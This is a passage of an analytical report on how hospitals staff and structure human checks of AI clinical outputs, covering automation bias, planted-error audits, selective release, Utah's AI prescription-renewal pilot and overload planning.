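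In March 2025, the federal court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of a case brought by six named patients go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd found they had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He dismissed the claim for wrongful denial of benefits. Courthouse News reports that three of the plaintiffs lost their claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members.

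Other insurers facing similar suits have denied that an algorithm handled the claims, and patients find it hard to prove otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. A log of which files the reviewer opened, and for how long, would show whether a person or an algorithm handled a claim. It would also protect a hospital whose reviewers do read the files.

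### When saved time becomes extra work

If AI makes checks faster, the time saved can protect reviewers at the peak, but only if managers don't fill it with more work. Suppose a better tool cuts the example desk's checks from 6 minutes to 5 without missing more errors. In normal hours, utilisation falls from 80% to 67%. A manager might then raise the normal load from 40 outputs an hour to 48, which brings utilisation back to 80%, with waits as short as before. But if harder cases or a software update pushed checks back to 6 minutes, utilisation would reach 96% and the average wait would rise from about 3 minutes to 27. Reviewers would then be under strong pressure to keep to 5 minutes, even though the checks needed 6.

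Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, propose that managers may convert expected savings into extra work before the checking work has shrunk. Their evidence is thin. Of the 64 Reddit threads they analysed, the main ones behind this proposal were about workload in general, and the few comments that linked it to AI were predictions or complaints, not accounts of something that had happened. Still, they sensibly advise hospitals to measure the checking that remains, and protect time for it, before counting automation as extra capacity.

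Parikh and Lexa (2026) explain in *Radiologist burnout* why radiology is especially exposed. Workloads have grown sharply over two decades, and many US radiologists' pay depends on how much they read. The time savings from AI are also doubtful. They cite a review of 48 imaging studies. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found a decrease with AI, but pooling the comparable studies showed no significant reduction. More than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

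### Workload limits and easier checking

Parikh and Lexa also cite several studies that support workload limits to reduce medical errors, but they give no figure for AI checks. A desk can set its own limit from its measured review times, preferably in minutes of work so that hard cases count for more.

With a limit, peak demand leaves the example desk with its backlog of 30 outputs instead of causing more missed errors. Managers therefore need a plan for the outputs above the limit, or they will drop it the first time the backlog causes trouble. Requiring each output to stay open for a minimum time is weaker, since a reviewer can open a draft and do something else.

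Making errors easier to find also helps. In Bartolucci and Vivo's rule, more effective review lowers the threshold, so reviewers examine more drafts. If links from each sentence to its source raised κ at the example desk from 0.3 to 0.36 per minute, a 5-minute check would catch as many errors as a 6-minute one does now. In one of the threads that Atiku and colleagues studied, several clinicians viewed AI record summaries more favorably because they could trace statements back to the source. But Sánchez warns that explanations software generates for its own answers can raise trust without helping the clinician tell right answers from wrong ones.

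### Independent first reads

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Participants in the face-matching experiment all decided alone first, but they still sometimes followed wrong advice. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if their own had been a guess, but only 7% if they had been definite. They could not look at the faces again before making their second decision, so a reviewer who can return to the scan may do better.

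*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar result in radiography. Participants interpreted images before they saw any AI feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. Interpreting images first may still reduce the harm, but Hua and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so their experiment can't show by how much.

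First reads also use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. If they added 2 minutes to each check, the example desk's peak would keep 8 reviewers busy instead of 6. A hospital could reserve first reads for outputs where an error would be most dangerous, plus a small random sample of the rest. Because the software would store both opinions, the hospital could use the sample to measure how often reviewers change their minds to match the AI.

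### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could plant errors among its AI outputs in the same way, provided the software stops every planted output before it reaches a patient or the record. Dratsch's experiment used 12 wrong suggestions to measure how easily reviewers are misled, but it did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps them alert.

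Small desks would learn slowly from planted errors. If the example desk planted errors in 1% of its outputs, reviewers would meet about two in each peak. The desk would need some 400 peaks to distinguish the 83% catch rate of 6-minute checks from the 78% rate of 5-minute checks. If reviewers approved 30 of the 180 peak outputs unread, the catch rate would fall to about 70%, and the desk could detect that in about 80 peaks. Planting five times as many errors would cut the time to a fifth but add 5% to the work at the busiest hours.

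The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If the tool usually errs by leaving out part of an imaging report, planting a dose that is ten times too high does little to test whether reviewers will catch its mistakes.

### Correction and override rates by hour

Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with the AI, as a possible safety signal that still needs testing. If reviewers at the example desk correct 10% of outputs in quiet hours and 7% at the peak, about 1,350 outputs from each period are enough to distinguish that difference from chance. The desk collects that many in eight peaks.

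The lung-clot study is a partial test. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of the tool's flags on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but these differences could be due to chance. Shift is also a crude measure of workload, and a larger share of night scans came from the emergency department. A hospital could test this better by comparing similar cases according to how long the queue was when the reviewer opened them.

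Rates for individual reviewers are much harder to interpret. The median radiologist in that study read only about five of these scans a month, or about seven flags a year. Radiologists who seldom opened the AI's evidence and those who opened it most often both rejected about 19% of flags, while a middle group rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some were ignoring the tool while others were examining it closely, a difference a manager could not see from the rejection rate alone.

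A drop in corrections at the peak is therefore a reason to have a second clinician re-examine a sample of the outputs accepted then. It is not yet proof of careless checking, because the software can also cause the drop. Parikh and Lexa note that some radiologists now write a statement in the report explaining why they disagree with the AI, which slows them down. If only a rejection needs a written reason, accepting is the quickest way through a long queue. Asking for a short reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove that incentive.

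## Deciding which outputs can be released without a prior check

Reviewers who skip checks to keep up with a queue make that choice alone and usually leave no trace of it. A hospital can make the same choice openly. Where no law requires a check, it can decide in advance which outputs may take effect unexamined, then test whether it chose well. It has four main options:

- Selective release: the hospital sorts outputs by risk, releases the low-risk ones and gives reviewers the rest.
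- Retrospective checks: an output takes effect at once, and a reviewer examines it later.
- Sampled checks: reviewers examine only a random share of the released outputs.
- Referral by the AI: the software releases the outputs it rates as safe and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer.

Retrospective checks move work out of the peak without reducing it, so the example desk would still have to check its backlog of 30 outputs afterwards. A late check hardly matters for a letter that a patient will read at the weekend, but a nurse may give an intravenous dose within minutes. Retrospective checks therefore suit outputs whose errors someone can still undo at that point.

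Having the AI refer uncertain outputs for checking reduces the work, but it depends on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty, because errors made with high confidence are released unchecked. A hospital can avoid this weakness by sorting outputs by kind, such as the drug or the type of message, but this method is less precise.

### The break-even at the example desk

Suppose the hospital can divide the desk's 60 outputs per peak hour into a low-risk half, with errors in 0.4% of outputs, and a high-risk half, with errors in 3.6%. These rates average to the 2% used in the previous section. The low-risk half then has 0.12 errors an hour and the high-risk half has 1.08. As before, a reviewer who spends r minutes on an output misses an error with probability e^(−0.3r).

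| Plan at the peak | Utilisation | Escaped errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes on everything | 120% | 0.20 |
| 5 minutes on everything | 100% | 0.27 |
| 10 minutes on the high-risk half, none on the rest | 100% | 0.17 |
| 9 minutes on the high-risk half, 1 minute on the rest | 100% | 0.16 |
| 8 minutes on the high-risk half, none on the rest | 80% | 0.22 |

A ten-minute check misses 5% of errors, so about 0.05 of the 1.08 errors in the high-risk half get through. All 0.12 errors in the unchecked half also get through, for a total of about 0.17. Selective release prevents about one escaped error every three or four peaks with the same staff. More than two-thirds of the remaining errors are in outputs nobody checked.

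A one-minute check of the low-risk half does slightly better still in the calculation, but opening the record would take up most of that minute. The eight-minute plan is probably the best of the five for a real desk, because it does better than spending five minutes on every output and also lowers utilisation to 80%. By the Erlang C formula, the high-risk outputs would then wait about 4 minutes on average.

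All of this depends on the 0.4%. If the hospital has sorted badly, some errors it expects in the high-risk half are really in the low-risk half. Call the true low-risk rate p and keep the overall rate at 2%, so that the high-risk rate is 4% − p. The ten-minute plan loses its advantage when

30p + 30 × (4% − p) × 0.05 = 0.27

which gives p = 0.73%. (If the high-risk half stays at 3.6% and the extra errors come on top, the figure is 0.80%.) For the eight-minute plan the break-even is lower, at 0.58%, because it checks the risky outputs less thoroughly.

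The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error in a low-risk output does half as much harm as one in a high-risk output, the break-even rises to about 1.2%. If it does twice as much, perhaps because nobody later in the process would notice it, the break-even falls to 0.4%, and the advantage disappears even if the hospital sorted perfectly. "Low-risk" therefore has to mean that errors are both rare and mild, so it is not enough for a hospital to sort outputs by how often the AI is wrong.

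### How many audited outputs establish a low error rate

Before the hospital releases any outputs without a prior check, it needs evidence that the error rate among low-risk outputs is below 0.73%. The usual method is to have careful reviewers audit a random sample, then calculate the highest true error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, that upper limit is about 3/n (the rule of three), so an error-free audit of 410 outputs would be enough.

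But a tool with a true rate of 0.4% would usually fail that audit, because 410 outputs would contain 1.6 errors on average. A larger audit can tolerate some errors and still establish the rate:

| Outputs audited | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 0 | 19% |
| 1,440 | 5 | 48% |
| 3,330 | 16 | 81% |

The example desk receives 210 low-risk outputs in its nine-hour day, so 3,330 outputs is about 16 days' worth. Auditing them at 10 minutes each takes 555 hours of reviewer time. Six-minute audits would save time, but reviewers would miss 17% of the errors, so a true error rate of 0.73% would be measured as about 0.6%.

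A safer tool is more likely to pass the 410-output audit, and one with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass about two times in three. A hospital should therefore begin with a narrow class of outputs in which it expects almost no errors, even if releasing that class saves little time. The average error rate of a broad class can also hide a high rate in one part of it. If one kind of letter makes up 5% of the low-risk outputs and has errors in 5% of cases, it adds only 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate, and an audit of 410 outputs would include only about 20 of these letters.

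After release, reviewers can check a random sample of outputs to see whether the error rate has changed. Suppose the desk checks 10% of its low-risk outputs, or about 630 in 30 days, which takes about two hours a day. At a 0.4% error rate, reviewers would expect to find 2 or 3 errors a month. An alarm set at 6 errors would go off falsely in about 4% of months, and if the error rate rose to 1%, it would go off in about 60% of months. The sample would probably reveal such a rise within two months, but by then several thousand outputs would have gone out unread. After a known change, such as a software update, the desk should do a new audit before releasing more outputs unchecked.

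### Laboratories and pharmacies

Clinical laboratories have released results without a human check for decades. In auto-verification, software applies fixed rules to each new result, such as checking that the value is within a plausible range and close to the patient's last result, that the instrument reported no fault, and that its latest quality-control run passed. If the result satisfies every rule, the software sends it to the patient's record. Otherwise, a technologist has to review it. Many laboratories release most routine results automatically.

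Laboratory auto-verification is an encouraging precedent, but laboratories have two advantages over teams that check AI drafts. Their rules are explicit, so staff can test each one with made-up results. Technicians also regularly run control samples with known values through the instrument, which reveals drift before many patients are affected. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires them to test the rules before first use, every year afterwards and after any change that could affect the rules. Laboratories must also be able to suspend auto-verification quickly.

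A hospital could adapt the laboratory control sample by running a fixed set of old cases with known answers through the AI each morning and after every software update. Checking the results is easy for a tool that extracts a dose or a diagnosis code. With free text, someone has to judge whether a differently worded summary still contains everything it should.

In US hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews a drug order before the first dose, except in emergencies or when a doctor controls the whole process. Some hospitals let the ordering software verify simple orders on a short list, such as a single dose of paracetamol in the emergency department. The list specifies each drug and dose, so a pharmacist can quickly read the whole policy and object to any item.

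### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial evidence for checking some outputs less than others comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial there of about 106,000 women, AI gave each mammogram in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest with the AI's result available. In interim results from about 80,000 of the women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

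Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

The mammography trial supports dropping a second check but has no direct bearing on dropping the only one, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It is also a limited guide to peak demand, because screening programmes book their patients and radiologists can spread the reading over the week. Hospitals should copy the trial's outcome measure, which is cancers that appear between screenings. These show misses regardless of what the radiologist and the AI thought, whereas most hospital audits can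 only compare the AI with another reviewer.

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own removes the only check. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for such a product in 2022. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had classified 1,100 as abnormal and 429 as normal.

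The tool recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), compared with only 795 (72.3%) in the hospitals' original reports. At 99.1% sensitivity, the tool cleared only 120 of the normal X-rays. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays as normal, of which 10 (7.7%) were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

The 7.7% is the figure to compare with a break-even rate, although a vendor would advertise the 99.1%. It is far above the break-even rate of 0.73%, but many of the abnormalities that specialists pick out are minor, and the ordinary reports missed far more of them, including 40 of the 617 critical cases. Counting only critical findings, one error in 130 is about 0.8%, but a single error is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4%. Hospitals would need a much larger sample before trusting the tool with critical cases.

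The time saving was also small. If the example desk handled only X-rays like these, the tool would release about 5 of the 60 that arrive each hour at the peak. That would save 30 minutes of work an hour, but the desk is short by 60 minutes. However, nearly three-quarters of the Danish X-rays were abnormal. A tool set the same way would release a larger share in general practice, where most X-rays are normal.

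### Gatekeeper or second opinion

Tinglong Dai and Shubhranshu Singh of Johns Hopkins University distinguish two roles for AI in patient care. It can act as a gatekeeper, assessing cases first and deciding which patients go on to a specialist, or it can provide a second opinion after the specialist has assessed the case. Only the gatekeeper role reduces the workload of busy specialists.

Take the single radiologist from the section on priorities, who receives 8 scans an hour, needs 6 minutes for each and is busy 80% of the time. Suppose 15% of the patients have the disease, and the radiologist and the AI each recognise 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two arrangements work out as follows:

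| Arrangement | Scans the radiologist reads | Radiologist's utilisation | Cases found per 100 patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | All | 80% | 90 |
| AI as gatekeeper | 22% | 18% | 81 |
| AI as second opinion | All, and 18% twice | 94% | Up to 99 |

The gatekeeper loses cases because a patient is diagnosed only if both the AI and the radiologist detect the disease. The second opinion can recover nearly all of these cases, but the radiologist must reread every scan on which the two disagree, and at 94% utilisation the queue becomes very long. Reaching the 99 also requires the radiologist to settle every disagreement correctly, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful.

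An AI used as a gatekeeper therefore needs much higher sensitivity than one used as a second opinion. If the AI recognises 99% of patients with the disease, the gatekeeper arrangement finds 89 of every 100, almost as many as the radiologist alone. The Danish tool reached that sensitivity only by also sending most of the normal X-rays to a person, so the nearly 80% cut in reading implied by the table isn't possible at that setting.

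### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor checking first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as the first known US effort to rely on AI alone for this. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company, and it did so for Doctronic, a telehealth company. The office and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, and the state has published it as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

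A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with prescription records in the Surescripts network and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the medicine is working. It then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It is approved to renew about 190 common drugs, but it is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

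The pilot thus combines selective release, by means of the drug list, with referral by the AI. The agreement adds the other two options in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed text set the first threshold at 250 patients in all. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

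The change is an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug, and a run of blood-pressure renewals would have counted towards releasing anticoagulant renewals without a prior check. Even 250 renewals without an error would only show that a group's error rate is below about 1.2%. The agreement also lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures.

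### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

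If the company reached phase three with these rates, its physicians would examine the 28 referred cases in every 100 requests, plus 4 to 7 of the renewals, or about a third of the total. About 6 renewals in every 100 requests would go out even though a physician would have held them for more information. This isn't an error rate, because a missing blood test is often harmless, but the results don't separate the harmless gaps from the dangerous ones. Doctronic had done some of this sorting for the early cases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the company's analysis put every disagreement at "minor-to-moderate risk" or below. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

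Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Of every 100 renewals, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9, and the second approved 6 of those 9. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second would also have questioned about 6 of the 91 that the first approved. Both would then approve about 85 renewals in 100, and neither would approve 3.

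By the same reasoning, two physicians would disagree about 12 times in 100, slightly more often than the first physician disagreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Physicians' agreement is evidently a rough way to judge renewals, and the AI may be about as good as the people checking it.

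The figures also have larger problems. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not catch what it had missed. Alan Smith, the chair of the medical board, noted at a meeting in May that patients may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not.

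### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter on 20 April asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient. A physician can adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

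The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal in phase one. That addressed the board's immediate concern but not its concern about phases two and three. On 21 May the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter and seek a joint meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two sides have since set up a working group.

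The dispute is about what to compare the AI with. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued that many renewals get little scrutiny now, because a covering clinician often approves them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. If the thorough reassessment the board has in mind seldom takes place, removing it does less harm than the board fears.

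The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Pharmacists know their customers and emergency doctors can examine their patients, but the AI has only a record of dispensed drugs and the patient's answers. Test results over time also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office still decided not to require access to the patient's full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

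The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Before each renewal of three anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent declines in health that suggest a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any positive answer would go to a physician. Patients would need current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. The memorandum had earlier justified the lighter approach partly on the ground that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The blood tests it then proposed for anticoagulants and the diuretic chlorthalidone suggest that the original sorting was too lenient. The office has since removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

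Accountability is less settled than the state's public statements suggest. Every renewal carries a physician's name, and the office says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are unchanged. But under the agreement, the state will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, although Doctronic's terms of service asserted that the company could not be liable for malpractice. The May memorandum called for that clause to be removed. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) had criticised the contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries, TechTarget reports. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to the phases themselves, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

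### The pilot in autumn 2026

Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, so physicians had to check every renewal before its release. Its 12-month term ran to October 2026. The office can grant extensions, and according to its published answers, the pilot would continue past that date only if the office decided it should. Federal regulators seem unlikely to end it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

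On 5 October, Utah extended the approach by announcing three more pilots and a role for outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams for it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the acne agreement as a clear example of the phased method.

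The acne agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's did not. At first, two physicians review every prescription. Before checks can become retrospective, and later cover only a sample of at least 10%, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules the drug out. The second test matters more because missing a hard stop does the most harm. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's verdict counted (91%) but pass if a match with either physician were enough (97%), so an agreement needs to specify whose opinion counts and what happens when two reviewers differ.

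In the acne and physiotherapy pilots, a severe harm to a patient or a critical failure triggers a return to full human review, much as the laboratory can suspend auto-verification. This safeguard works only if enough reviewers are available. At the example desk, the eight-minute plan keeps four reviewers busy at the peak. If the hospital had to stop releasing low-risk outputs automatically and go back to spending six minutes on every output, it would keep six reviewers busy.

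## Planning for overload before it happens

A hospital can settle most of its rules for handling overload in advance, starting before it switches on an AI tool. It can't work out a fair way to cope when it suddenly needs six reviewers, has four, and the queue is growing.

### Counting the work before launch

*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, covers an April 2026 panel where leaders of three US health systems described AI tools that find more patients than their staff can handle. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said Stanford considers, for example, how many more cardiologists a tool that analyses heart ultrasounds would require. "Let's do the calculation before we roll something out," he said. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine pointed out that when a tool spots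 possible heart disease on a CT scan, the patient then needs an ultrasound and an appointment, each with its own wait. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia had already built a tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for neurological conditions, and it found more patients than the team could handle.

A tool like Jefferson's creates new work, unlike a drafting tool, which produces documents that somebody would have written anyway. Staff have to check each flag and then arrange tests and appointments for the patients it identifies. If a hospital takes 200 chest scans a working day and a new tool flags 5% of them, checking the 10 flags at 6 minutes each takes an hour. If reviewers confirm 4 of them, and each patient needs a 45-minute ultrasound and a 30-minute appointment, the follow-up takes another 5 hours.

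Running the tool on old scans adds a backlog on the first day. A year's 50,000 scans would produce 2,500 flags, 250 hours of checks and 1,000 more patients for the heart clinic. If the clinic has room for 6 extra patients a day and new scans fill 4 of those places, seeing the patients from the old scans at 2 a day will take 500 working days.

The checking desk needs its own estimate. Suppose the example desk works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., with its peak from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. Judging by daily totals, it appears to have room for 30 more outputs. If a new tool adds 10% to every hour's arrivals, 48 outputs are waiting at 1 p.m. instead of 30, and 24 remain at 5 p.m. The 5 p.m. backlog grows to 36 the next day and 48 the day after. To finish by 5 p.m. on an average day, the desk can accept only about 12 more outputs a day, an increase of about 3%.

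In draft guidance, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to include everyone involved in a patient's pathway in discussions about using an algorithm. In the chest-scan example, that would include the heart clinic, which gets most of the extra work.

An estimate of the checking workload can also fail because the patients change. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. A manager who planned the checks from patient numbers would have expected about a third less work.

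### What each measure does at the example desk

Dana Smetherman and colleagues suggest that radiology practices set backlog levels in advance and link each one to an action, Radiology Business reports. The table shows what several actions would do at the example desk if taken one hour into the peak, when 10 outputs are waiting. It assumes that a fifth of the outputs, 12 an hour, come from optional tools, and that each of the others takes 8 minutes to produce by hand.

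| Action | Waiting at the end of the peak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Waits of up to 36 minutes |
| Call in two reviewers, who start half an hour later | 0 | 3 hours of their time |
| Postpone checks that can wait | 30, none of them urgent | Later results, and three hours to catch up |
| Pause the optional tools | 6 | Findings that nobody else was looking for |
| Raise the optional tools' threshold to halve their flags | 18 | Some of those findings |
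| Accept only 50 outputs an hour | 10, with 20 turned away | Somebody else has to deal with the 20 |
| Pause the optional tools and do the rest by hand | 31 | Slower work |

The order runs roughly from actions that keep every check to actions that leave something out.

### Calling in reviewers and postponing checks

An academic emergency radiology division in the US lets radiologists on shift message colleagues at home, who log on and read scans until the list is manageable. Radiology Business' *ER takes page from Uber, using 'surge' teleradiology staffing during peak demand* gives a rule of thumb of calling for help when several scans have gone unread for more than an hour. The division pays helpers by hours worked and time of day, and 22 of its 23 radiologists took part. After it took on a new emergency department, its workload rose by 15%, while median turnaround rose only from 42 to 44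 minutes. But the division also raised its scheduled hours from 76 to 90 a day, or 18%, and those extra hours alone may explain why turnaround rose so little.

At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a lead radiologist can start a paid two-hour shift for a colleague who is on academic or administrative time. According to Health Imaging's *'Ad hoc' shifts and radiology 'maestros'*, leads did so 35 times in a year, most often on Mondays, in the early afternoon and during the launch of new imaging software. A hospital should therefore expect to need extra readers when it launches an AI tool. Each extra reader at the Philadelphia hospital read 40 to 100 plain X-rays per shift, or one every 1.2 to 3 minutes. The hospital's team liked that the shift attracts fast readers, but it is doubtful that speed makes someone good at checking AI drafts.

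Helpers take time to arrive, so the desk has to call them early. If the example desk calls two helpers when 10 outputs are waiting, the backlog reaches 15 at most and clears by the end of the peak. If it calls them when 20 are waiting, 20 are still waiting when the peak ends. Outside reviewers can help too. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that 20–30% of institutions use remote radiology services, and some can call on them during surges or to clear a backlog. The hospital would have to train these reviewers on its AI tools beforehand.

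Extra reviewers help less when the next step is also at capacity. *Cumulative Weighted-Average Acuity Level*, a study of emergency department surges, found that adding clinicians is not enough when nurses and beds are also short.

Postponing checks lets reviewers do them thoroughly, but it works only for as many outputs as the desk can check later. After the peak, the example desk has enough spare capacity to clear 40 postponed outputs between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. The average peak leaves 30, but chance alone would leave more than 40 on about a quarter of days. The excess would wait overnight or need an evening reviewer. The hospital should list in advance which outputs can wait, and until when.

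### Pausing tools and raising thresholds

A hospital should pause only tools that create work nobody would otherwise do. Pausing an AI scribe during an overload makes the overload worse because clinicians then have to write their notes themselves.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. A numerical threshold set in advance might have prompted the decision sooner. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9–10% before the pandemic to 15% in the third week after the first case. If Michigan followed this average, a rule to reconsider any tool whose alert rate rises by half would have applied about a week before the pause.

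Pausing also loses correct warnings. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the newer version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan's rates, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients, and about 25 of those would have sepsis. It flagged patients with sepsis a median of 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests that suggest they suspected sepsis. Pausing it would therefore save about 190 checks, but about half of those 25 patients would lose more than 7 hours' warning. The version Michigan paused in 2020 was less accurate, so pausing it probably lost fewer useful warnings.

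Raising the alert threshold pauses only some of the alerts. A model as accurate as Michigan's would flag roughly half as many patients if its threshold were raised so that it caught 40% of sepsis cases instead of 60%, assuming the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of the same width. It would also miss about 8 more cases per 1,000 patients. A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold, since the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Each hospital has to choose a higher threshold and test it on its own patients before an overload.

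Many hospitals also mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that muting reduced a sepsis model's accuracy score to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Early false alarms had muted later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. That result comes from one regional health system that had not tuned the model to its own patients, but the same could happen elsewhere. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting an alert through if the patient's score has risen sharply since the last one.

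### Capping the work accepted for review

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on the total time reviewers spend in each period, with unfinished work carried over to the next. Its central result is that review time never exceeds the cap, however much work arrives, but the backlog grows without limit if the work accepted per period exceeds the cap on average.

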